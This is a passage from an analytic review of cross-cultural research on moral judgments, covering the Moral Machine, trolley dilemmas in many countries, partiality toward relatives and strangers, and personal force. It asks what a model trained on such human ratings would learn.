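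The clusters match accepted cultural groupings only loosely. Awad and colleagues used the algorithm to sort countries into nine clusters, then paired each cluster with one of nine groups on a well-known map of world cultures. Under the best pairing, 54% of countries fell in the matching group. That is far more than random clusters achieved, but the nine clusters put Vietnam with Britain and the United States, and Brazil with Poland and Russia.

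National statistics also predicted some of the differences. Visitors from more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives and for saving the young, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.5. Visitors from countries with a stronger rule of law had a stronger preference for sparing people who crossed legally over those who crossed illegally. A rise of one standard deviation in the rule-of-law index went with a rise of 3.4 percentage points in this preference.

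Countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for high-status characters. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality might lead people to accept it. In their supplement, they also suggest that richer people may be over-represented among the site's visitors, particularly in unequal countries, and may be protecting people like themselves. If so, part of the difference between countries comes from who visited the site.

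### Who visited the site

An optional survey at the end of the session asked about age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and 492,921 people completed it. None of these characteristics changed any preference by as much as 0.1 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. Men were 0.06 less inclined than women to spare female characters, and respondents one standard deviation more religious than average were 0.09 more inclined to spare humans over pets. (The article calls the figures for men percentage points, but on this scale 0.06 would mean six points.) No characteristic reversed a preference. Men, for example, still favoured sparing women over men, but less strongly than women did.

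About 70% of the visitors were male, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. With effects this small, correcting one of these imbalances changes the results little. If men are six percentage points less likely to spare women, moving from a pool that is 70% male to one that is half male raises the overall rate of sparing women by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points.

For a fuller check, Awad and colleagues divided US respondents into 300 cells by age, sex, income and education, and weighted each cell to match its share in a census survey with 15 million records. They dropped 20 cells that had no respondents and together held less than 4% of the population. Reweighting made little difference to any preference except sparing pedestrians, and the five strongest preferences stayed in the same order.

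This is reassuring about age, sex, income and education, but it still assumes that the visitors in each demographic cell think like everyone else in it. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and they did not repeat the exercise for the other 129 countries. They suggest that their sample may resemble the people most interested in driverless cars and most likely to buy one early. A car maker could reasonably consult that group, but it leaves out most of the pedestrians whom the cars could hit.

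The worldwide averages also depend on how many people visited from each country. The United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France supplied many of the decisions. Giving every country equal weight, as *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* does, would count Luxembourg as much as India, while weighting by population would give China and India the most weight. Awad and colleagues consider all three options defensible but open to criticism.

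### Switch, Loop and Footbridge in 42 countries

The car dilemmas combine many attributes, so they don't show clearly whether people accept sacrifice in itself. The site's "Classic" mode removed the cars and the varied characters. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) used this mode in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* to present three sacrificial dilemmas in random order. They kept the countries where at least 200 people answered all three.

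In each dilemma, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and visitors say what a man in blue should do. In *Switch*, he can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In *Loop*, the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the boxcar saves them only because it hits the one person and stops. In *Footbridge*, he can push a large man off a bridge into its path. Pushing involves personal force and uses the victim's body to save the five, and people generally judge it worse than flipping a switch.

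On average across the countries, 81% of participants endorsed sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, which led Awad and colleagues to suspect that it comes from basic features of human thinking rather than local norms. The shared order fits that idea but doesn't rule out norms that most societies share. Bago and colleagues later found broadly consistent results in 45 countries.

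Acceptance of sacrifice varied considerably between countries. Within Asia, Vietnamese participants were the most willing to endorse it and Chinese participants the least. Differences caused only by small samples should shrink as samples grow. The gap between Switch and Loop was indeed similar across countries with many participants, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among those countries. Awad and colleagues therefore infer that culture strongly affects judgments about pushing.

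An earlier survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö used random samples of about 1,000 people per country. Jiang and Harvey (2025) report in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* that 81% of the Americans would act in the switch case, compared with 52% of the Chinese. In the footbridge case, the figures were 39% and 22%. Comparing the United States with China or Japan exaggerates the typical difference between Western and Eastern countries, because in the website data the United States was among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice, and China and Japan were among the Eastern countries least willing.

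Smaller comparisons can also be misleading. Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser found Russians less willing to endorse sacrifice than a mixed sample of Americans, Canadians and Britons, but a larger survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö found no such difference between Russians and Americans.

A majority vote would hide the gap between Americans and Chinese. Both random samples would produce the labels "flip the switch" and "don't push", even though they differ by 29 percentage points on the first and 17 on the second. A method that keeps the proportions, such as fitting weights to individual choices, would preserve the difference.

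Which people are chosen within a country may matter at least as much as which country they come from. In the random sample, 39% of Americans would push the man. American visitors to the website belonged to one of the more willing groups in a set of countries where an average of 51% would push him. Some of that difference could come from wording or from the years between the two studies, but the visitors were also unusual. Of the roughly 20,000 who completed a survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. They leaned left and were not very religious. Awad and colleagues note that acceptance of pushing has risen over recent decades and reaches 45% to 60% among people born after 1990, so youth alone might explain much of the visitors' greater willingness. Because opinion is so evenly split, a modest change in the raters' ages could reverse the majority label for Footbridge.

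### Relational mobility as an explanation

Awad and colleagues propose that acceptance of sacrifice depends partly on *relational mobility*, how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Where mobility is low, people keep the same friends and partners for life and find it hard to replace them, so offending them is riskier. Other research has found that people have less trust in someone who endorses sacrifice in a trolley problem, and are less keen to have them as a partner. People in a low-mobility society therefore have more reason to avoid expressing that opinion, and perhaps come to find the idea unthinkable.

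Across the 23 countries with a measure of relational mobility, acceptance of sacrifice was higher where mobility was higher, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. The association remained after Awad and colleagues controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity. These results favour the first account over the opposite prediction, which is also plausible. Where people are free to change partners, they have to compete to be chosen, which might make them more careful to appear trustworthy.

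These correlations are between national averages and rest on few cases. The Asian countries account for most of the pattern. Among them the correlations reach 0.95, 0.83 and 0.93, but the reported significance levels imply only six such countries, and the 95% confidence interval for Loop runs from 0.05 to 0.98. The other countries cluster together, with high mobility and high acceptance. The six countries differ in many ways besides relational mobility, and a regression on 23 cases can separate the effects of only a few of these differences. The visitors may also have differed, if the site attracted less typical people in some countries than in others.

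The explanation also assumes, without testing it, that endorsing sacrifice damages a person's reputation in low-mobility societies. As Awad and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments showing such damage took place in Western countries with high mobility. And a correlation between countries does not show that, within Japan or Turkey, the people with the fewest chances to make new friends are the ones who refuse to flip the switch. A better test would measure mobility, expected disapproval and judgment in the same individuals, and then vary whether others will see their answers. Relational mobility is a reasonable hypothesis with some support, but a developer could not safely use it to predict the judgments of people in a country that nobody has surveyed.

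### What people would do and what they think others accept

Jiang and Harvey examined the role of other people's opinions more directly. They recruited 94 English and 94 Chinese participants online and gave each group the switch and footbridge dilemmas in its own language. Each dilemma had one version in which the victims would die and another in which they would suffer severe injuries without life-changing consequences. Participants first estimated how many people out of 100 would judge the sacrifice morally acceptable. They then estimated how likely they would be to do it themselves, from 0 to 100%.

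Both groups gave higher figures for the switch than for the footbridge, and neither distinguished reliably between death and injury. Both also rated their own likelihood of acting below the share of people they thought would accept the action. Earlier studies that asked for participants' own moral views had found the reverse. In one that Jiang and Harvey cite, 85% of people said they would act but only 65% called it permissible. Jiang and Harvey suggest that people like to see themselves as more principled than others, and so assume that others would accept a sacrifice they themselves would hesitate to make.

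Jiang and Harvey found that Chinese participants were less inclined than English participants to act in the impersonal switch dilemmas, but found no reliable difference for the footbridge dilemma. Chinese participants also reported a lower likelihood of acting overall, although both groups gave similar estimates of how many people would accept the act. The gap between what participants would do and what they thought others would accept was therefore larger in the Chinese group. Jiang and Harvey speculate that both groups expected about as much disapproval but the Chinese participants cared more about it. This would fit with earlier research in which Chinese participants' most common reason for not flipping the switch was that they had no right to intervene.

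The evidence for these differences is weak. The overall difference between the nationalities was not statistically significant (p = 0.075), and the two patterns that were significant were small. The follow-up tests also appear to treat several ratings from one person as if they came from different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The Chinese participants were younger (27 on average, against 40), and about two-thirds were women, compared with half of the English group. About half of those first recruited in the Chinese study came through acquaintances of earlier participants, and people who know each other may think alike.

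Even so, the results illustrate how a question's wording can create or remove a cultural difference in training data. Suppose a developer wants a model to learn how acceptable it is to flip the switch, and asks raters how many people would accept it. The English and Chinese answers would be nearly the same, and models trained on them would be too. If the developer instead asks the same raters what they would do, the Chinese answers would be lower, and a model trained on them would rate flipping the switch as less acceptable. The developer could easily conclude from the second dataset that the two groups hold different moral principles, when they may differ only in how much disapproval they are willing to risk.

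The third question on the website was what the man in blue should do. The answers are advice to a stranger, so a system that gives advice might reasonably learn from them, but they are a weaker guide to what respondents would do in the man's place.

### Forced choices and equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which of two groups the car would kill, and they had no way of saying that it should ignore whether someone is old, rich or female. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the site therefore made forced choices look like a wish for unequal treatment.

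A study asked 2,352 people from Britain and the United States how self-driving cars should be programmed, with each question covering a single attribute, such as sex or age. The samples roughly matched each country's population in age, sex and ethnicity. A randomly chosen half had to pick a side, for example killing men to save women or the reverse, while the other half could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally. When forced to pick, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. About 80% of the group with that option also chose it for children and the elderly. The number of lives was the only attribute for which equal treatment was not the most popular answer.

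In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the attribute. Most people still chose it, including 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for status, but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obey the law over those who break it. In a third study, nearly 90% of 993 Americans chose a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car would have to swerve, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

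Under the logistic rule, a model trained on the forced choices would turn an 87.7% share into a utility gap of about 2 between a woman and a man, which is a large preference compared with the earlier examples. Yet almost everyone who had the option not to distinguish between the two took it. The forced choices may show how people break a tie, and a model that has no option for a tie will treat the tie-breaker as a value people hold.

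In a reply printed with the article, Awad and colleagues point out that the wording favoured equality, because the first two options in the main study mentioned killing and the third did not. They suggest that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described the third option just as accurately and made it far less attractive. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in their second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, although large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status.

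The reply also argues that visitors who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, and that the effect of age would have disappeared if everyone had done so. This argument is weaker than it seems. Suppose about 80% of the site's visitors wanted age to make no difference, the same share as among the British and American participants, and those visitors chose at random. The other 20% could then have produced an effect of at most 0.20, well below the 0.49 that the site recorded. Either the visitors held different views, or many people who want a car to treat ages equally still lean towards the child when they have to choose.

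Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the site. After their 13 decisions, visitors could set a slider for each attribute, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, most settings still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. People most often chose equal treatment for gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving, all of which had shown weak effects in the choices. The two measures clearly conflicted only on social status, where visitors' choices had favoured people of high status but they most often set the slider to equal treatment.

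Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices, not at the midpoint. This may have kept some people close to their earlier choices. The pattern was similar when the analysis included only the sliders that people had moved, but that does not remove the influence of the starting position.

Both the sliders and the survey show that most people do not want cars to consider status or gender. Their results differ on age, so a developer would get a different model depending on which method they used. The objection weakens the findings on sacrifice much less, because saving more lives remained the most popular choice even when people could ask for equal treatment. Bigman and Gray studied only two Western countries, so it is unclear whether people elsewhere would choose equality as often. The strong preference for women in the Southern cluster could be a view about how cars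 should behave, or just a more consistent way of breaking ties.

### Samples, cultures and behaviour

All these studies compare samples, and two samples can differ even when the countries they come from do not, for instance if one contains more graduates. The website also offered only ten languages and assigned visitors to countries by their internet connection, so a Brazilian student in Berlin would count as German.

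A cultural difference is more credible when it appears in samples recruited in different ways. Chinese participants were less willing to sacrifice than Western ones in Ahlenius and Tännsjö's random samples, among visitors to the website, and in Gold and colleagues' laboratory experiment. For most other pairs of countries, the only evidence in these studies comes from the website.

The link between these answers and behaviour is even weaker, because no choice on the website caused a real death and every dilemma stated its outcome with a certainty that no driver or car would have. Gold and colleagues used real consequences, but these were far milder than a death. Awad and colleagues expect that opinions about self-driving cars may change once the cars have killed identifiable people.

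A model is fitted to the answers of the people who took part, so the difference between samples is the relevant one for predicting what it will learn. A developer who trains a model on answers from the website's Chinese visitors can expect it to resemble those visitors, but would need evidence about Chinese people who never visited to claim that it represents Chinese opinion.

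## How social distance from the victim changes judgments

Everyone on the tracks in the 42-country comparison was a stranger to the person answering. A developer can't learn from those answers what people in different countries think about harming, sacrificing or helping someone they know. These are separate questions, and a person who favors a relative on one may not on the others. A woman might think it as wrong to hit a stranger as to hit her brother, refuse to sacrifice her brother for five strangers, and still split a windfall equally between him and a stranger.

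On each question, cultures could differ in *level*, which is how severe or generous people's judgments are overall, and in *slope*, which is how fast their concern falls as social distance grows. In an invented example, people in one country rate the wrongness of an injury to a friend at 90 out of 100 and the same injury to a stranger at 80. A second country, with ratings of 75 and 65, has a lower level and the same slope. A third, with ratings of 90 and 60, has a steeper slope.

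When a model has to choose between harm to a friend and harm to a stranger, its choice depends on the gap between the two ratings. Adding raters from the second country would leave the average gap at 10 points, while adding raters from the third would widen it and make the model more protective of friends. The level of the ratings matters for other tasks, such as deciding whether a single act is bad enough to condemn.

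### How wrong it is to harm someone close

In *Does it matter who harmed whom?*, McKee, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked 6,354 people in Brazil, China, South Korea, Romania, the United Kingdom and the United States about twelve short scenes. In six of them, someone hurts another person's feelings, for example by mocking a man whose girlfriend has left him. In the other six, the harm is physical, as when a woman pours hot coffee on a man who insulted her. Each scene had four versions, because the agent (the person doing the harm) and the victim could each be either an insider, such as a member of the participant's family, or an outsider, such as a stranger.

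Each participant read four scenes with the same type of harm, one for each combination of agent and victim, and rated how morally wrong the act was from 1 to 100. They also rated how close they felt to the agent and to the victim, from 1 to 5. McKee and colleagues subtracted the victim's closeness rating from the agent's, for a score from −4 (much closer to the victim) to +4 (much closer to the agent).

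They then fitted a model that starts from a baseline rating and adds or subtracts points for each feature of the case. The baseline rating, for a Brazilian participant who reads about one insider harming another and feels equally close to both, is 83.8 for emotional harm and 91.6 for physical harm.

| Change in the wrongness rating | Emotional harm | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Insider harms outsider | +3.5 | +0.1 (not significant) |
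| Outsider harms insider | +2.9 | +3.9 |
| Outsider harms outsider | −1.9 | −2.3 |
| Each point closer to the agent, when insider harms insider | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Each point closer to the agent, when insider harms outsider | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Each point closer to the agent, when outsider harms insider | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| Each point closer to the agent, when outsider harms outsider | −3.7 | −2.7 |
| Participant from China | −15.4 | −15.9 |
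| Participant from South Korea | −4.9 | −3.5 |
| Participant from Romania | −3.2 | −2.1 |
| Participant from the United Kingdom | −10.2 | −4.0 |
| Participant from the United States | −15.5 | −7.5 |

Suppose a Brazilian feels three points closer to relatives than to strangers, and equally close to everyone within each group. When a stranger insults someone, the model predicts a rating of 92 if the victim is a relative and 82 if the victim is another stranger. For physical harm, the predicted ratings are 99 and 89. So when the agent is a stranger, the victim's closeness raises the predicted rating by about ten points.

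When the agent is a relative, the predicted rating is no higher if the victim is also a relative than if the victim is a stranger. For insults it is slightly lower, at 84 compared with 87, and for physical harm both ratings are 92. Participants may have thought of an insult between relatives as an ordinary family quarrel, though they were not asked.

McKee and colleagues report robust support for two rules: people judge insiders less harshly than outsiders for doing harm, and they judge harm to insiders more harshly than harm to outsiders. But their coefficients support each rule in only half of the comparisons. Participants were more lenient towards an insider than an outsider when the victim was an insider, but harsher on the insider when the victim was an outsider. Psychologists call this second pattern the *black sheep effect*, in which people judge members of their own group more severely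 for breaking its norms. A model trained on these ratings would learn that it matters who harmed whom, rather than a simple rule that harm to strangers matters less.

The differences between countries are larger than most differences between versions. McKee and colleagues had expected collectivist cultures, which emphasise ties to the group, to distinguish more sharply between insiders and outsiders. They conclude that the results do not support this, because overall severity did not follow collectivism. On a common index where low scores mean more collectivist, China scores 20, South Korea 18 and the United States 91, yet the Chinese ratings were closer to the American ratings than to the Korean.

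This argument is about how severely people in each country judge overall, but the expectation was about how much their judgments change with social distance. The model allows overall severity to vary by country but treats the effects of closeness and group membership as the same in all six. If Koreans did distinguish more sharply between insiders and outsiders, the model could not detect it. McKee and colleagues also write that the insider effects appeared consistently across all countries, but the coefficients are averages over the six, so they can't confirm that claim. The data are online, so other researchers could add a term that lets these effects differ by country.

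Even the differences in level may come partly from who took part. The Brazilian participants were 78% women and 23 years old on average, and answered advertisements aimed at university students, who received course credit. The Americans were 54% women and 35 years old on average, and came from a commercial survey panel. Two-thirds of the Romanians filled in paper forms, unpaid, on campuses and in other public places in Bucharest. The model has no term for age or sex, so if young women judge harm more severely than others, some of that severity will appear as a Brazilian trait. Reweighting would be difficult because data on sex are missing for 44% of the Korean participants.

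The rating scale also makes slopes hard to compare. The predicted Brazilian rating for a stranger who hits a relative is 99, which leaves no room for a higher one, while the Chinese prediction is about 83. Brazilians might care more about the difference between a relative and a stranger than the scale let them express.

Some evidence suggests that the effects of social distance differ between cultures, though it concerns closeness to the person who acts rather than to the victim. McKee and colleagues describe three experiments in which Wang and colleagues compared how East Asians and Americans respond to honesty and deception. East Asians tended to reward a friend's honesty more than they punished a friend's deception. Americans rewarded honesty more than they punished deception whether the other person was a friend or a stranger.

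A wrong can also be remote because it happened in another country or long ago. In *Moral Parochialism and Contextual Contingency Across Seven Societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues argued that moral condemnation evolved to benefit the person who condemns. They reasoned that people gain most by condemning acts within their own social surroundings, and so predicted that people would judge recent, local wrongs more severely and pay attention to what authority figures say. The results from the seven societies fitted this prediction overall. According to a news report, *Study shows moral judgment influenced by locality, time and authority figures* (2015), people condemned an act more strongly if it took place in their own community than in a distant country, and condemned acts from long ago less strongly.

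Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, dispute this conclusion for acts that involve injustice. The reply, *Moral parochialism misunderstood* by Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), describes the rival view that the study was meant to test. On that view, all else being equal, judgments about harm, rights or justice will not depend at all on distance in space or time, or on the opinions of authorities.

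Whether the result supports the view depends on the standard applied. Suppose people call a theft in their own village very bad and the same theft abroad merely bad. Fessler and colleagues define the view so that any softening counts against it, but the same answers would support it if the test were only whether people still think the distant theft is wrong. Judgments do soften with distance, but not enough to make a wrong act acceptable.

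Even if judgments change with social distance in the same direction in all seven societies, the size of the change could differ greatly between them. The comparison also mixes social and geographic distance, because people in a distant country are usually strangers too.

### Whom one may sacrifice

Hao and colleagues found that 65 students mostly refused to harm a relative or best friend to spare five strangers. The researchers also ran two larger experiments with the classic runaway train, in which the victims would die. In the first of these, 306 students rated whether they should sacrifice each of five possible lone victims, from 1 (very much should not) to 6 (very much should). The victims were a stranger, a relative, a best friend, a person they disliked and a criminal.

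In the switch version, 120 students would sacrifice the stranger but not the relative, and seven would sacrifice the relative but not the stranger. Students also protected relatives a little more than best friends. Seventeen would sacrifice the friend but not the relative, and four would do the reverse. Students protected criminals less than strangers, as did users of the Moral Machine website.

The relationship seems to matter at least as much on the footbridge as at the switch. Only 48 students treated the relative and the stranger differently on the footbridge, because most would push neither. Of these, 46 would push only the stranger and two would push only the relative, a ratio of 23 to 1, compared with about 17 to 1 for the switch.

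Comparisons between countries have the same problem. If few people in a country would sacrifice even a stranger, the percentage who would sacrifice a relative cannot be much lower, so the country will appear to have a shallow slope. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing odds, as the logistic rule does, instead of subtracting percentages.

In the last experiment, Hao and colleagues divided 628 students into five groups, each of which considered only one kind of lone victim. Students were less willing to sacrifice a relative or a best friend than anyone else, but the ratings no longer differed reliably between relatives and friends, or between strangers, criminals and people they disliked. The researchers suggest that people make finer distinctions when they see the victims side by side. A developer who shows each rater all five victims may therefore collect ratings that change gradually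 with social distance, while one who shows each rater a single victim may collect ratings that only separate close people from everyone else, even if both use the same rater pool.

The "latent fairness" in the title of Hao and colleagues' article comes from comparing these judgments with students' ratings, also from 1 to 6, of how familiar they were with each victim and how much they liked them. The researchers reversed the sacrifice scale so that a high score meant a strong wish to protect the victim. For relatives, protection scored lower than familiarity or liking. For strangers and criminals, it scored higher than both. Protection therefore fell less with social distance than familiarity and liking did, and the researchers infer that students were trying to keep their relationships from determining their judgments.

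This inference assumes that the scales are equivalent, but a 5 for "moderately like the person" may not represent the same amount as a 5 for wanting to protect them. Students may also have protected strangers because they object to killing anyone, which would keep those scores high even if they never considered fairness between friends and strangers. The data do show that people can feel nothing for a person and still refuse to sacrifice them, so a model could not predict these choices from closeness alone.

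Hao and colleagues note that collectivist cultures draw an especially marked line between insiders and outsiders, which would make social distance affect judgments more. They also suggest that the Chinese emphasis on harmony encourages fairness towards people one dislikes, which would weaken the effect. All of their participants were students, apparently all in China, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect is stronger or weaker there than elsewhere.

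### Whom one should help

The best comparison between countries that includes relatives and friends is about giving money. For *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) added questions to the 2020 Gallup World Poll, which reached nationally representative samples totalling about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Respondents imagined that they had earned $1,000, or a comparable local sum, and had to split it all between two other people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from the respondent's country. The other was a family member, a friend, a neighbour, someone of the same religion, or someone of the same ethnic background. Each respondent answered for two of these five, then split the money between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

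Giving more to the closer person shows partiality, and an equal split shows what Cappelen and colleagues call *universalism*. They interpret the split with a formula:

share given to the closer person = a / (a + b)

Here a is the weight the respondent gives to the closer person's welfare, and b is the weight given to the other person's. The formula assumes that each doubling of a person's money adds the same amount of welfare, so an extra dollar matters less to someone who has more. The best split is the one at which an extra dollar would add the same weighted welfare whichever person received it. Someone who gives $750 to a friend and $250 to a stranger is therefore giving the friend's welfare three times as much weight. Doubling both weights leaves the split unchanged, so the split shows the slope but not how generous the respondent is overall.

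On average, people gave about 63% of the money to the closer person, ranging from 54% in Ethiopia to about 74% in China, India and Israel. If the formula held for these averages, the closer person's weight would be about 1.2 times the more distant person's in Ethiopia and 2.8 times in China. These ratios come from gifts of money, so they don't measure how people weigh one life against another.

Most countries lie well inside that range. In the questions involving only compatriots, the average country gave the stranger 38%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The closer person's weight is about 1.6 in an average country, 2.0 in a country one standard deviation below the average, and 1.3 in a country one standard deviation above it.

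People favoured family most in 55 of the 60 countries, and friends came second in 42. But regions differed in which recipients people treated more equally. People in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East were relatively even-handed when both recipients were compatriots, while Western Europeans were especially even-handed between compatriots and foreigners. A model that represented each culture's partiality with one number would not capture this difference.

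Cappelen and colleagues found that richer countries tended to be slightly less universalist, although psychologists have often described rich Western countries as unusually universalist. The correlation between national income and universalism was −0.24, and −0.43 for splits between compatriots.

They also found that graduates and people in big cities were more universalist than their compatriots in rich Western countries, but less so in low- and middle-income ones. A developer who recruits urban graduates in every country could therefore overestimate impartiality in rich Western countries and underestimate it in poorer ones. These gaps are small, as are those for age and sex. Men gave the more distant person about 2 percentage points less than women did, whereas the gap between China and Ethiopia was 20 points.

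To check whether respondents thought their partiality was right, the researchers asked a random half to do what they considered morally right. These people gave the closer person only 0.6 points less than the other half did. Asking them to assume that both recipients were equally good people made no significant difference. Most of the partiality in these answers therefore seems to reflect what people believe they should do.

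The money was hypothetical, so the answers may not reflect what people would actually do. Cappelen and colleagues cite earlier work in which answers to such questions correlated strongly with real-money choices and actual donations, but that work was done only in the United States. In the global data, countries with more universalist answers had more people who said they had helped a stranger in the past month (a correlation of 0.36). The researchers also cannot rule out that people in some countries were more eager than people elsewhere to appear fair to the interviewer.

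In 11% of decisions, people gave more to the distant person than to the closer one. Among people who made such choices, those who gave more to strangers were less likely to report having helped a stranger. The researchers inferred that many of these answers had been recorded the wrong way round, and they reversed the answers of 6.8% of respondents. They acknowledge that this correction is one-sided, because it changes only answers that favoured the distant person. The main comparisons gave very similar results with the raw data.

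Answers to the question may also reflect self-interest, because money given to a relative may come back to the giver, especially where extended families share their income. Cappelen and colleagues found lower universalism in societies with tight kinship ties and suggest that people there historically benefited economically from loyalty to relatives. Respondents in such societies may also expect to share in what their relatives receive.

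Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, measured moral concern more broadly. They surveyed 6,665 people through universities in 36 countries. Participants placed each of 30 entities, from relatives and friends to outsiders, villains, animals and plants, in one of four zones, which scored from 3 for the inner circle of moral concern to 0 for outside the moral boundary. Total scores could range from 0 to 90, and the average was 46.

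This total does not separate how much concern a participant has overall from how steeply that concern falls with distance. A participant who gives 15 entities the full 3 points and the other 15 none scores 45, as does one who gives 15 entities 2 points and the others 1, though the second participant's concern falls far more gently. Kirkland and colleagues acknowledge that the total does not show which entities people care about. If nearly everyone put their family in the inner circle, a higher total would suggest that concern falls more gently, but the extra points could as easily come from concern for forests as for strangers.

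Participants who were more trusting than others in their country had higher totals. Kirkland and colleagues write that the link with trust also holds between countries, but their country-level estimate is small and its confidence interval includes zero. National income, democracy and the murder rate did not predict the total either.

### Whether the slope differs between cultures

For gifts of money, the slope differs between countries, but much less than between individuals. A respondent's country explains 8.4% of the variation in Cappelen and colleagues' measure, so two people from the same country differ, on average, almost as much as two people picked from the whole sample. Some of the variation between individuals must be error, because each person answered at most three questions. If half of the variation within countries were error, the country's share would rise to about 15%, and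 most of the variation would still be within countries.

In Kirkland and colleagues' survey, country explained only about 4% of the variation. It may explain more in whole populations, since students in Lagos and Seoul may have more in common than Nigerians and Koreans in general.

The evidence on harm and sacrifice is weaker. McKee and colleagues found clear differences in level between their national samples but did not report a test of slope. The large trolley surveys involved only strangers, and Hao and colleagues varied the relationship without comparing countries. The results on money are not enough to conclude that Chinese raters would protect relatives more strongly than Ethiopian raters would in a sacrificial dilemma, because someone can favour their brother when giving presents and still think that nobody may kill a stranger to save him.

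To test directly whether the effect of the victim's relationship to the rater differs between countries, researchers would need to recruit similar samples in several countries and give them the same dilemmas, with a relative, a friend and a stranger as the lone victim. They would then estimate the effect separately for each country, using a response scale on which answers don't bunch at either end. Until then, a developer who adds raters from another country can expect the overall severity of a model's judgments to change, but cannot predict whether the model will become more or less willing to sacrifice a stranger for a friend.

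## How physical distance from the victim changes judgments

Physical distance usually goes along with social distance, but a friend may be far away and a stranger nearby. If a model trained on human judgments gives less weight to people who are far away, it may have learned to respond to physical distance itself, or only to social distance and other things that usually come with it.

Suppose a student in Berlin reads that fumes are making garment workers in Dhaka ill. The workers are thousands of kilometres away, but they are also foreigners she has never seen. She can do little for them, and millions of other people could help just as well. Any of these other facts might weaken her sense of duty, even if the distance had no effect.

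Experiments can also mix up distance with foreignness. *Observers' motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors' intent* (Staples, Plaks and Rutar, 2024) describes earlier research on how people weigh a killer's intentions, which varied distance by setting the killing either in Canada, where the participants lived, or in Russia. Russia is further away, but it is also a foreign country that Canadians have opinions about. The comparison by Fessler and colleagues between wrongs at home and wrongs in a distant country has the same problem.

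Harm at close range raises a different difficulty, because in the footbridge dilemma nearness comes with a push, and also with touch.

### Nearness, touch and pushing

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, separated the three. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston, paid them $3 each, and gave each person one version of the footbridge dilemma. A workman with a heavy backpack stands on a footbridge, and a man named Joe can stop a runaway trolley from killing five others by dropping the workman in front of it. Participants rated how morally acceptable this would be on a nine-point scale.

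| Version | What Joe does | Near the victim | Touches him | Uses personal force | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard footbridge | Pushes him with his hands | Yes | Yes | Yes | 154 |
| Footbridge pole | Pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes | 72 |
| Footbridge switch | Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside the victim | Yes | No | No | 160 |
| Remote footbridge | Opens the trapdoor with a remote switch | No | No | No | 82 |

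Each version differs from the next in only one respect. Moving the switch away from the victim did not significantly change the ratings (p = 0.74), and neither did using a pole instead of bare hands (p = 0.23). But people found pushing the workman with a pole less acceptable than opening the trapdoor from beside him, by 0.40 standard deviations (p = 0.006).

The result makes it unlikely that distance matters as much as pushing, but with groups of 82 and 160 people, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations. Joe's remote switch is also a very mild form of distance, and people might respond differently if he were in another country.

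Greene and colleagues also asked participants how likely Joe's plan would be to work in real life. People who thought things would probably turn out worse than described gave lower ratings, even though the instructions told them to suspend disbelief. The difference in ratings between pushing and the trapdoor remained after the researchers adjusted for these expectations. The same adjustment would be useful in research on distant victims, because people may doubt that help sent abroad will arrive.

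A second experiment, with 91 online volunteers, replaced the trolley with an overloaded speedboat. To save five swimmers, the agent has to get rid of a passenger who cannot swim. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), the volunteers rated pushing him out by hand 2.28, pushing him out with an oar 2.33, and accelerating so that he fell off the back 3.30. Again, pushing the victim lowered the ratings much more than touching him did.

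In all four footbridge versions, Joe uses the workman's body to stop the trolley, so the death is a means to saving the five. Greene and colleagues also tested cases in which the death is a side effect. In one, Joe has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will divert the trolley, and knocks a man to his death on the way. The collision involves personal force, but people did not rate this case significantly lower than two cases without personal force. They gave clearly lower ratings only when Joe deliberately pushed the man aside.

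The researchers found a similar pattern when they reanalysed 19 dilemmas from an older study. Where the harm was a means, cases with personal force scored 2.92 and cases without it scored 3.58. Where the harm was a side effect, cases with personal force scored 4.53 and cases without it scored 4.25, so personal force did not lower the scores.

Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, calls the personal-force explanation approximate. It does not account for people's dislike of firing a fake gun at someone, which takes only a finger on a trigger. Greene also points out that people do not ordinarily think of personal force as morally relevant. If a friend phoned from the tracks for advice, you probably wouldn't ask whether he would have to push the man or could use a switch.

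A model trained on those judgments would still learn to treat pushing as worse. If its data contained only the switch and footbridge dilemmas, and its only relevant feature was how far the agent stands from the victim, it could also wrongly attribute the whole difference between the cases to distance. In a trapdoor dilemma, it would then rate using a switch beside the victim as much worse than using a remote one, although the people in this experiment rated the two about the same.

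### Personal force in 45 countries

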